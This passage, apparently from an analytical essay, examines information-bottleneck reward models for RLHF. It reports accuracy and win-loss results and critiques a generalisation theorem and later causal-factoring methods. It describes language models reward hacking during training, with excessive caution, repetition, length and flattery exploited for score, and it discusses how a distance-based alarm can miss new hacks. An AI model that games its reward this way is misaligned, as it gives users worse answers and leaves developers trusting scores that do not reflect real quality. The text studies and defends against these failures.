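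The main difficulty is the choice of unseen data. The reward model learns from one distribution of answers, and optimisation then moves the language model towards a different one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, good predictions on the first distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the second. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. A test on ordinary answers would hardly detect this. But if the system generates 1,000 answers and picks the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is bad and gets picked, which makes bad answers about 630 times as common. No bottleneck bound for independent examples covers this shift, because the reward model's mistakes determine where the distribution moves.

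For the idea that discarding irrelevant information improves generalisation, Miao and colleagues cite Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, a paper on estimating a camera's motion. Its theorem limits the average gap to at most

√(2σ² I(X;Z) / n)

multiplied by a factor below 1 that shrinks with the depth of the network. The formula resembles the bound of Xu and Raginsky, except that I(X;Z) has replaced the information between the weights and the training set. For the memorising encoder, with 50,000 examples and at most 1 bit in the code, it gives less than 0.003, while the true gap is 0.5.

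The theorem avoids this counterexample by assuming that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be "conservative", but it rules out compression. If each combination of input and weights gave a different prediction, the prediction would identify the input. Because the prediction depends on the input only through the code, the code would also have to identify the input. I(X;Z) would then equal H(X), meaning that the code would keep all the information in the input. The theorem therefore can't explain why compression helps.

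The experimental evidence is better. Miao and colleagues trained ordinary and bottleneck reward models from four language models. On test pairs from the training datasets, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. On four other benchmarks, the bottleneck models were more accurate in all 16 comparisons. The table gives the average accuracy over those four benchmarks.

It also shows results after reinforcement learning, on prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a rival system that used an ordinary reward model and the usual KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point. The last two columns give wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

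| Language model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, bottleneck | Bottleneck only, wins–losses | With distance penalty, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 56.3% | 59.8% | 34.9%–28.4% | 42.8%–16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 61.5% | 37.6%–32.9% | 45.2%–20.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.4% | 60.2% | 25.1%–27.3% | 42.1%–18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 65.4% | 29.7%–37.8% | 33.9%–27.1% |

The bottleneck improves accuracy slightly, and least for the most accurate model. On the harmlessness prompts, the bottleneck alone lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four language models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on such prompts. The ordinary reward model did much worse without the KL penalty, so the bottleneck clearly helped, but it did not replace the penalty's limit on how far the language model may move.

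The distance penalty in the last column provides such a limit. It measures how far an answer's code is from the codes of the original model's answers, relative to their usual spread in each direction. With this penalty, the system beat the rival for all four language models. Miao and colleagues also use the distance to detect reward hacking, by tracking the share of answers whose distance would occur less than 1% of the time among the original model's answers. In their plots, this share rose sharply when reward hacking began.

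Both the penalty and the alarm depend on what the code retains. If a bad answer produces the same code as a good one, both get the same score and distance, and no other measure computed from the code can separate them. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because GPT-4 identified the hacked answers from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition. A new kind of hack might not match any of them.

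Later work questions whether the bottleneck removes the right features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) objects that it relies on "implicit notions of relevance", and proposes scores built from a small number of non-negative factors. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part for features such as length and flattery. It keeps a bottleneck penalty on the causal part and trains the encoder so that a second network can't predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. It reports better results than earlier methods and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

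But preference data alone can't establish which features are causal. If people chose the longer answer in most training pairs, length predicts their choices. The training objective then favours keeping length in the causal part, because that part has to predict preferences and the other part must not. Length plays the same role here as colour in the colour-and-shape example. To separate length from quality, a developer needs more evidence, such as pairs of answers that differ only in length.

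The most useful evidence for a safety claim is a test of the final language model. People would judge a random sample of its answers to realistic prompts, with extra samples of the most dangerous kinds. If they found no failures in 10,000 answers, the failure rate on those prompts would be at most about 0.0003, provided that the judges recognised every failure and the model behaved the same way in deployment. Further training against the reward model would change the distribution of answers again, so the developer would have to repeat the test.
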